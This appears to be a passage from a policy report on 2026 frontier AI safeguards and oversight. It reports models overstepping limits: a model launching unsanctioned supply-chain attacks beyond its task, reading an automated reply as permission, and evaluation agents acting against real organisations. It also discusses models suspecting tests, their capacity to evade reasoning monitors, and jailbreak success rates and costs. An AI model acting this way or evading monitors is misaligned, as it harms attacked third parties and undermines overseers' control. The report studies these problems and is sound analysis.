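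The institute had turned off the classifiers designed to block such activity. The user had set a legitimate exercise, Astra went beyond it, and nobody attempted a jailbreak. The 29.2% figure therefore doesn't measure a criminal's chance of getting help from Astra.

The result is, however, relevant to OpenAI's other requirement, that its safeguards contain harmful actions the model takes by itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, presents Astra as better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the company's tests, which used unusually hard cyber tasks, Sol attacked a planted target outside its task 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. In UK AISI's simulation, Astra behaved worse than Sol.

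Both results can be correct because OpenAI planted two specific targets next to the exercise, while the institute gave the model a whole simulated internet. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero in its test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. The British result supports that warning, since the improvement evidently didn't carry over to a test designed by somebody else.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Help Net Security reports the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of the attacks might not have happened if a person had been there to refuse, but many customers use agents so that nobody has to answer such requests.

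### Why the system card gives a lower figure

The system card, published 25 days before UK AISI's post, gives different numbers for the simulation. It reports that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly.

Chance can't explain the difference between 12% and 29.2%, because with 499 runs the margin of error around 12% is only about three percentage points either way. Combining the two sets of runs in the system card gives about 6%, which is even further from 29.2%. If the institute had later stopped counting partial attacks, that wouldn't explain the difference either, since a narrower definition should lower the rate.

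The institute must therefore have changed something else between the two reports, such as the scenarios, the version of the model or the scoring. Neither the system card nor Help Net Security explains what. It is safest to treat the figures as results from two versions of the test and to use each set only for its own comparison. The later figures show that Astra attacked more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions. The earlier ones show that clear instructions prevented nearly all the attacks. Neither set estimates how often Astra would attack in ordinary use, because the institute chose situations likely to lead to attacks.

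### Did Astra think the attacks were real?

Astra's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked only because it had inferred that nobody could get hurt, the test would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. UK AISI regards this as the main limitation of its results.

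A model can mistake a real environment for a simulation. According to the institute's findings in the system card, models from other developers had incorrectly described parts of their environment as simulated before they acted against real targets. Such a mistake would not lessen the harm to a customer whose systems were attacked.

Comparing runs in which Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested with runs in which it didn't could help show whether that suspicion affected its behaviour. OpenAI did this with a different test, a simulation of its employees' coding work. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57% fewer on tasks in which neither model had voiced suspicion. This suggests that awareness of the test didn't cause the improvement there. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments on its own simulation when the system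 card appeared.

The comparison may miss things a model suspects but doesn't write down, which is a bigger problem with Astra than with earlier models. UK AISI measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without written reasoning, using the time a person would need as the measure of difficulty. That time rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra. Astra also followed instructions about what to put in its written reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol.

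When Astra uses tools, OpenAI runs a monitor alongside it that is meant to stop attacks the user didn't request. The monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end the conversation. The institute concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it had limited time and didn't test whether Astra does so.

In OpenAI's own tests, a monitor built for one kind of sabotage caught nearly all of it when it could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning, but the company's production monitor sometimes failed to raise its most urgent alarm. OpenAI also acknowledges that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. No one has published the rate of supply-chain attacks with the classifiers and the production monitor switched on, which would show how well the released product contains such attacks.

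### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with the institute's figure of 60 out of 499 in the model's system card. Less than a month later, however, it shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October, according to a September 2026 Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

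UK AISI had found much the same fault in GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI could weigh that result against its own tests, which had shown the model to be better behaved than its predecessor. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI found the fault itself. Events may also have made the company more cautious. At around the same time, Help Net Security notes, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics. Without the internal results for both models, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse or OpenAI had raised its standard.

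There is no sign that a government evaluator played a part in the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. AISI published its simulation results on 28 September, the day the press reported the shelving, but they were about GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had known the earlier figures since before that model's launch at the start of the month. None of AISI's posts up to 26 October is about GPT-6.1 Astra. Of the OpenAI models discussed so far, only GPT-6.1 Astra is known to have had its launch stopped by a test result, and that result came from OpenAI's own test.

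GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't appear to have reached the public since. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

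## Weaker safeguards elsewhere, in rival and open-weight models

OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it can't control other companies' models. If one model refuses a request, an attacker can try others and use whichever is easiest to jailbreak. If that model is capable enough for the planned attack, strong safeguards on the others won't protect the victim.

### Four models under the same attacks

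In July 2026, FAR.AI measured how much the leading models' safeguards differ. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team tried all 1,500 on each model in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the 72 harmful requests in a domain.

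| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost on Grok 4.5 was $24. These figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

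The two zeros are good evidence but not proof. After 1,000 failures, the share of random attacks that work could still be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so up to 300,000 combinations could work even if the sample was representative. The expert's 500 attacks also failed, which makes such a high number less likely, because on the other two models they succeeded far more often than random ones.

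The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. In a check, the automated graders missed about 24% of the answers that human reviewers judged to be real jailbreaks. If they missed answers at that rate throughout, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal.

Newer models aren't always safer. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had about as many or more in the other domains. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the previous models from the two companies that did well, also had none. This fits UK AISI's earlier finding that differences in robustness come mostly from how much a company invests in safeguards.

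Timm and colleagues graded whether a model gave specific, relevant help, but not whether the help was correct or how much it would add to an attacker's abilities. A model's capability also limits how well it can substitute for another. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, put Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyber abilities in a similar range to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a much weaker model than the one behind Fable 5. A jailbroken Gemini is therefore a poor substitute for a jailbroken Fable 5 in a difficult cyberattack, but it may be good enough for an easy one.

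### A floor for safeguards

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. Under the standard, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. FAR.AI calls the standard a floor, and a model that meets it may still be insecure. Models that fail it lack protection that other developers already provide.

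This is close to the least demanding meaning of "sufficient", which is that safeguards withstand known attacks. It is somewhat stricter because the tests combine known techniques in new ways, so a developer that blocks only the exact prompts people have posted online would probably fail.

The standard's main advantage is that it allows comparisons between companies. Developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which shows whether they have improved but not whether a rival's are better. However, FAR.AI's comparison covers only a limited set of attacks, and the terms "reasonable" and "reliably" are somewhat open to interpretation. Timm and colleagues also accept that a full safety case needs much more.

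Criminals can also use a public ranking to choose which model to try, but the added harm is probably small, since anyone can try several models and see whose safeguards fail. FAR.AI shared its full findings with the companies before publication and removed operational details from the public version. Publishing the ranking lets customers and officials ask xAI and Google why their models lacked defences that OpenAI and Anthropic had.

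### Why GPT-5.6 passed one test and failed another

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its public launch on 9 July. FAR.AI tested the model the following week and found none, which does not necessarily contradict AISI's results.

FAR.AI chose its attacks in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a particular model's responses because running them at this scale would have cost too much, although such methods can work especially well against the most robust models. UK AISI's experts could adapt their attacks and saw how OpenAI's classifiers labelled each attempt, while FAR.AI had only the access that ordinary customers have.

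The two groups also tested the model on different tasks. FAR.AI sent chat messages with a few scripted follow-ups and graded the replies. It didn't test the model on long tasks as an agent, where some of UK AISI's jailbreaks worked.

Repairs may also explain part of the difference, because OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks UK AISI reported. If those repairs were the main reason, UK AISI's experts should now need much longer to break the public version than the few hours they often needed before launch. Neither UK AISI nor OpenAI is known to have published a retest of the public version. GPT-5.5 fits the same pattern. UK AISI broke it in six hours in April, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the week of 29 June.

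FAR.AI's researchers don't seem to think the clean result contradicts the universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. One of them appears to have co-written the AI Frontiers article on jailbreak disclosure, which cites both that jailbreak and the leaderboard research. Together, the tests suggest that Sol's safeguards would stop a person who copies techniques from the internet, but not a skilled team with inside information. Neither test shows how long a skilled criminal with an ordinary account would need to get past them.

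### Safeguards that anyone can remove

xAI and Google can strengthen the safeguards on Grok and Gemini for every user at once, because the models run on servers they control or can set conditions for. The developer of an open-weight model loses that ability when it publishes the parameters. Its classifiers, account checks and monitoring are separate systems that don't come with the download. Refusal training does, because it is part of the parameters, but whoever has the parameters can change them until the model stops refusing.

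AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. It calls the risk from releasing a dangerous open-weight model irreversible, because people can copy the parameters and run them on unmonitored private machines.

Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that adapting or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its performance intact. A company that tests only performance wouldn't notice the weaker protections.

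FAR.AI's research shows how easy it is to get answers from a jailbroken open-weight model. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to write many of their harmful requests, then used its answers to build the marking scheme. So Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were refusing requests that a freely available model had already answered, although the researchers don't report how accurate those answers were.

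### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished assessing it three weeks later. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers without adding classifiers, as many users would. It tested the American models with the safeguards the public gets.

GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave the model ten agentic exploit-development tasks, it never refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with cyberattacks when the request doesn't sound malicious. The second test is more informative about criminal use, because criminals have no reason to state their purpose.

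GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. The public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

SaferAI, a non-profit, reported a worse result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. This fits CAISI's findings if SaferAI's tasks, like the exploit tasks, didn't state a malicious purpose.

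CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities on par with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Irregular found that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of long attacks but couldn't finish them, and that it solved none of the challenges in one test of such attacks.

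CAISI had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, measuring its capabilities and cost, but reported no test of its safeguards. CAISI (2026) found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap had appeared to be only two months. On a set of difficult hacking exercises, CAISI estimated a success rate of 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

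DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's cyber tasks, but the institute's testers got past the refusals with little effort. At advertised prices, one long attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker could afford about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which may partly make up for DeepSeek's lower ability.

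CAISI warns that refusal tests measure only how easily an open-weight model can be misused through prompting, because people who run the model themselves can remove the refusals. Testing what the model can do after a hostile user has modified it is more useful for deciding whether to publish its parameters. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes such a test from August 2025, in which the company trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The modified model still did worse than the closed model o3, which OpenAI rated below its High threshold in biology.

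### What a finding can still change

An evaluator has most influence before the developer publishes a model's parameters. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, reported that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits. The model also completed UK AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot planned to publish the parameters by 27 July and isn't known to have changed its plans because of the assessment.

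Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back the parameters of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks may be enough to improve refusal training, but users can undo that training once the parameters are released. The delay did more lasting good if defenders used the time to repair their systems.

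After a model is released, a finding can still influence who buys it. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports the evaluation of AI when federal agencies buy it, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests making the Minimal Standard a condition of public contracts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers who hid instructions in the material a model read could hijack Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An agency that reads such results can choose a safer model or add its own protections, but this doesn't stop a criminal from using a weaker model they have already downloaded.

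Public warnings are similarly limited because they can't withdraw models that people can already download. In 2025, CAISI warned that security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models could put application developers, consumers and national security at risk, which could only make users more careful. Companies that rent out access to open-weight models can do more, by adding classifiers and monitoring for the kinds of requests that CAISI found a model doesn't refuse.

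Defenders can also use findings about capability to estimate how long they have before open-weight models catch up. At the gap of four to seven months that UK AISI measured, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, between August and November. The institute cautioned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump in capability. The open-weight model Kimi K3 hadn't done so by July. It achieved the most serious kind of exploit in none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average.

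### The argument from available alternatives

Developers can cite these models with weaker safeguards to argue for loosening their own, since refusing help that GLM-5.2 gives anyway inconveniences honest users without preventing an attack. OpenAI's framework allows this argument, and Anthropic made a similar one in the dispute over Fable 5.

Safeguards can seriously inconvenience defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with Claude models, but their safeguards misclassified the analysis as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a letter that month that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

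The argument fails if every developer relies on it, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and 1% succeed using an open-weight model. Two companies, A and B, sell more capable models that would raise the success rate to 3% without safeguards. If both companies have strong safeguards, there is one successful attack a year. If only B's are weak, all the attackers use B's model and there are three.

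Company A can now correctly say that weakening its safeguards would add no attacks. Once A has weakened them, B can say that strengthening its own would prevent none, because attackers would switch to A's model. By this measure, neither company's model adds any risk, yet together they cause two extra attacks a year that wouldn't happen if both had strong safeguards.

The example assumes that attackers can easily switch models. FAR.AI describes a race in which an attacker may give up, or attract attention, before finding a model that helps. Suppose every attacker tries A first and is refused, then half try B and the rest settle for the open-weight model. The total is two attacks a year instead of three, so A's safeguards prevent one attack a year even though B's are weak. A developer that assumes every blocked attacker will find another model underestimates what its own safeguards achieve.

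A model with weaker safeguards can justify loosening another model's limits only if it is as good at the task in question. Kimi K3 and the best closed models can all work on an exploit, but their ExploitBench results show a large difference in what they can finish. The availability of GLM-5.2 may justify looser limits on tasks it performs well, such as finding simple flaws, but not on attacks that only a model like GPT-6 Astra can complete.

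The argument is stronger when the alternative is an open-weight model, because that model will remain available whatever its developer does. The developer of a closed model can fix its safeguards within days. If a company loosened its own safeguards because Grok 4.5 was easy to jailbreak in July, it would have to keep testing Grok so that it could tighten them again as soon as xAI fixed the problem.

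FAR.AI's Minimal Standard would partly solve this problem, because it compares each developer with the defences that others already use, not with the weakest model on the market. If every developer had to meet it, B would have to improve, and A could no longer cite B's weakness. Governments or large customers would have to insist on the standard, since a company that gains users by refusing less has little reason to comply voluntarily. The standard also can't restore safeguards that someone has removed from an open-weight model.

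Developers of open-weight models could use the argument too, defending a release by saying that the new model is only slightly more dangerous than those already available. If each release is 10% more capable than the last by some measure of dangerous ability, seven releases nearly double that ability, though each step is small. A fixed limit, such as the High threshold OpenAI used for gpt-oss, avoids this.

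## Who can act on an evaluator's finding

A fixed limit on dangerous abilities constrains developers only if somebody can enforce it, and the British and American bodies that test models cannot. When they find a weakness, the developer may act on it, or another part of the government may intervene. The European Commission has had its own enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

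| Body | Can it require access to a model? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No, it relies on agreements with developers | No, but its parent department can impose export controls |
| National Security Agency, under the June 2026 order | No | No |
| UK AISI | No | No |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, within the EU |

### The American order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 to set up a voluntary government review of new models' cyber abilities. Nothing in section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also concludes that the government encourages early access but doesn't require it. Press accounts left it unclear whether companies have to take part. NTD's *Trump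 Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026) reported that companies "would be required" to submit their models "on a voluntary review basis".

The order provides for four steps:

1. Agencies build a classified set of tests for cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that definition.
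3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) share responsibility for this process and had until 1 August to design it. They must consult the Commerce Department, but the order does not explicitly give a role to CAISI, Commerce's AI testing team.

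Press accounts also simplified the timing. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) described a 30-day review before release. In the order, 30 days is the maximum, and the period ends when other trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. OpenAI, for example, gave partners GPT-5.6 on 26 June. If a full 30-day review had come first, officials would have had the model from 27 May, 43 days before its public launch.

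The order covers what models can do in cybersecurity, but not biological weapons. It doesn't require tests of their safeguards and sets no penalty for a bad result. Two equally capable models would go through the same steps even if testers had broken one's safeguards in six hours and failed to break the other's.

The order also included plans for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Officials later accused Anthropic of not waiting for the clearinghouse before releasing Fable 5. Waiting might have given defenders more time to repair their systems, but checking Fable 5's safeguards wasn't part of the clearinghouse's job.

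The administration had considered going further. When CAISI announced its new testing agreements in May, Cybersecurity Dive reported that mandatory government reviews of all new models were under consideration. Mitchell writes that Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, his former AI czar. It isn't clear how much Trump removed from the order. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May.

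### From an American test to a decision

If CAISI found a universal jailbreak in a new American model a week before launch, it could only report it to the company, because its agreements with five American developers are voluntary. The company would then decide whether to fix the jailbreak, delay the launch or go ahead. CAISI has no public pass mark to hold the company to, and Cybersecurity Dive noted in May that nobody outside CAISI knew which testing standards it would use.

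The public might never hear about a jailbreak that CAISI finds, since CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing its research. OpenAI did report UK AISI's successful attacks on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in its system cards, but it could have left them out.

Other officials have more power than CAISI's testers. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners because the White House asked it to. Neither step depended on a published test or a written standard for safeguards. Pompilio refers readers to "AI Governance by Phone Call", a Lawfare analysis of the June order.

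Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that Trump described its principles as "morally binding". An auditor could confront a company's board with a bad test result, but the accord gives the government no legal means to make the board act on it.

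Trump then created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check and enforce compliance. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he said in an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

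Kupor's model would be stronger than the accord, but auditors also need a standard to audit against. An auditor can check whether OpenAI's staff held the required reviews before a launch, but it is harder to check whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

The task force has so far concentrated on incidents in which models overstep their instructions. It announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but MeriTalk's account of an interview a week later described mandatory reporting as still under consideration. In that interview Jay Clayton, the task force's head, discussed Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. He said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations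 and prevent a repeat. Officials would learn from incident reports about harm that has already occurred, but a jailbreak found before launch may not count as an incident.

### British advice without powers

UK AISI can attack a model's safeguards, suggest repairs and inform ministers, but it can't order a company to do anything. The minister Kanishka Narayan described this role in a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). The institute builds evidence for government decisions and had tested more than 30 models by April. The government believed that regulators should control the vast majority of AI systems where people use them, for example in medicine or finance. That approach is poorly suited to jailbreaks of general-purpose models, because a criminal who uses a jailbreak to attack a hospital doesn't answer to a medical regulator.

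In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The MPs listed ten gaps, including the lack of a legal right to test models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and any power to restrict or halt deployment. They also pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government and a company assess a model differently.

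Prime Minister Burnham has proposed international safeguards instead of a domestic bill. On 30 November he told MPs that humans should keep control of AI systems, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should assess how companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had said the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go. No frontier AI bill is known to have reached Parliament since.

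Without a bill, British findings mostly influence how potential victims prepare. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when AISI published its Zero Energy results in December, and the publication didn't affect the model's availability. But the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, responded with urgent advice to British organisations. It told them that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, according to TRT Haber, and that they should disconnect systems that don't need the internet.

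### Losing access to models

In September, UK AISI also had trouble getting models to test. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute, although American testers had access. Kelly reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model.

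Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

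Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an American official who said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners got the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, so the policy can't have kept the institute away from every unreleased model. Officials may have let it test Astra after American testers had finished.

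The request shows a weakness in voluntary testing that has little to do with companies' willingness to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic could have been willing to let AISI attack their safeguards and still have had strong reasons to comply with their own government. If American tests last until launch day, a promise to share the model afterwards gives British testers no time to get flaws fixed before the public can use it.

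The administration withdrew the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited by The Straits Times. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately comment. OpenAI says AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the institute evidently regained access to at least some models. AISI has no legal protection against another such request.

### The evaluator's own incident

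UK AISI had also restricted its own testing that summer, after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. Its staff discovered this on 28 July and began investigating within an hour, Cyber Daily reports. They found 19 unsanctioned actions.

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately turned off some of the models' safety filters. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The institute ended the tests it was running and didn't resume most of its highest-risk cyber work until about 1 October.

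The incident doesn't discredit AISI's findings about safeguards, since a team can be good at breaking classifiers and still give an agent too much freedom. But because of the pause, AISI couldn't run its full range of cyber tests for most of September, when Anthropic and OpenAI launched several of their most capable models. AISI kept investigating after it resumed testing, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, according to AISI's list of posts.

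### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission intervene if it suspects that a company that puts a model on the European market isn't meeting its obligations, or that the model poses a systemic risk. The Act doesn't require developers to get approval before a launch.

The Commission can first demand documents. If these aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider has to give access, which can include source code. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the Commission to a risk. A report from UK AISI or a private red team could prompt such an alert, though it wouldn't force the Commission to act.

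If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission may first talk to the provider and accept binding commitments. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

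A universal jailbreak would be useful evidence in such a case, but the Commission would still have to connect it to a systemic risk. Its case would be much easier to prove if the jailbreak also showed that the company had failed to meet a specific criterion it had set for itself under the EU Code of Practice.

The Commission isn't known to have used its powers to restrict or fine any of the models discussed so far. GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 all launched before the powers began. GPT-6 Astra launched a month afterwards, making it the first main test case in which the Commission could have intervened from the start. A month is a short time to gather documents, evaluate a model and justify an order.

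Even a quick order would apply only in Europe. The Commission could make OpenAI withdraw a model from European customers, but somebody elsewhere could still use it to attack a European company. The order would protect Europeans mainly if OpenAI chose to fix the model everywhere rather than give up the European market.

### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These measures can expose weak safeguards, but they don't require a state official to approve a launch.

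California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit or set a minimum strength for safeguards. A developer with a vague framework can therefore comply more easily than one that promised a specific result. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for these companies.

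*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. If the state asked developers to report how long testers took to break each version of their safeguards, for example, outsiders could compare companies without a new approval system. These figures would not reveal how to carry out an attack, though companies might object that they help criminals choose a target.

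### Arguments for a binding gate

A binding gate would let a public authority stop a release until the developer met a safety requirement. Supporters argue that a company shouldn't be the final judge of a risk that falls mostly on other people. The Commons committee wants a government accountable to Parliament to decide which risks are acceptable. It also wants stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a dangerous model's parameters.

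The campaign group ControlAI proposes turning UK AISI into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that voluntary testing was failing to provide enough assurance and that AISI needed statutory powers. That argument has become stronger since Anthropic withheld a model from AISI in September 2026, which critics could only warn might happen in 2024.

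Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let a court halt a model's release or use under narrow conditions, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to order the halt, and no other agency could suspend the model.

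The bill would also require outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to review developers and their models regularly, and to report an imminent risk of this kind directly to the government within 72 hours. An Anthropic spokesperson said the government should be able to "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

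Going to court would be better than the Fable 5 order, because officials would have to present evidence and Anthropic could answer it. But the threshold would be hard to apply to a jailbreak. Suppose testers estimate a 5% chance that criminals will use a jailbreak to cause $10 billion in damage. The possible loss is ten times the $1 billion threshold, but the expected loss is $500 million, half the threshold. It is unclear from Baker Botts' summary which figure counts. If a judge required proof that the attack would probably happen, even a universal jailbreak of a very capable model might not meet that standard.

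### Arguments against one

The Trump administration's main objection is that a gate would slow American companies and help their rivals. Kupor argued that slowing down wouldn't stop adversaries from advancing, and pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it is a weak substitute for preventing a biological attack, because a court can't undo the deaths and the company may not be able to pay the damages.

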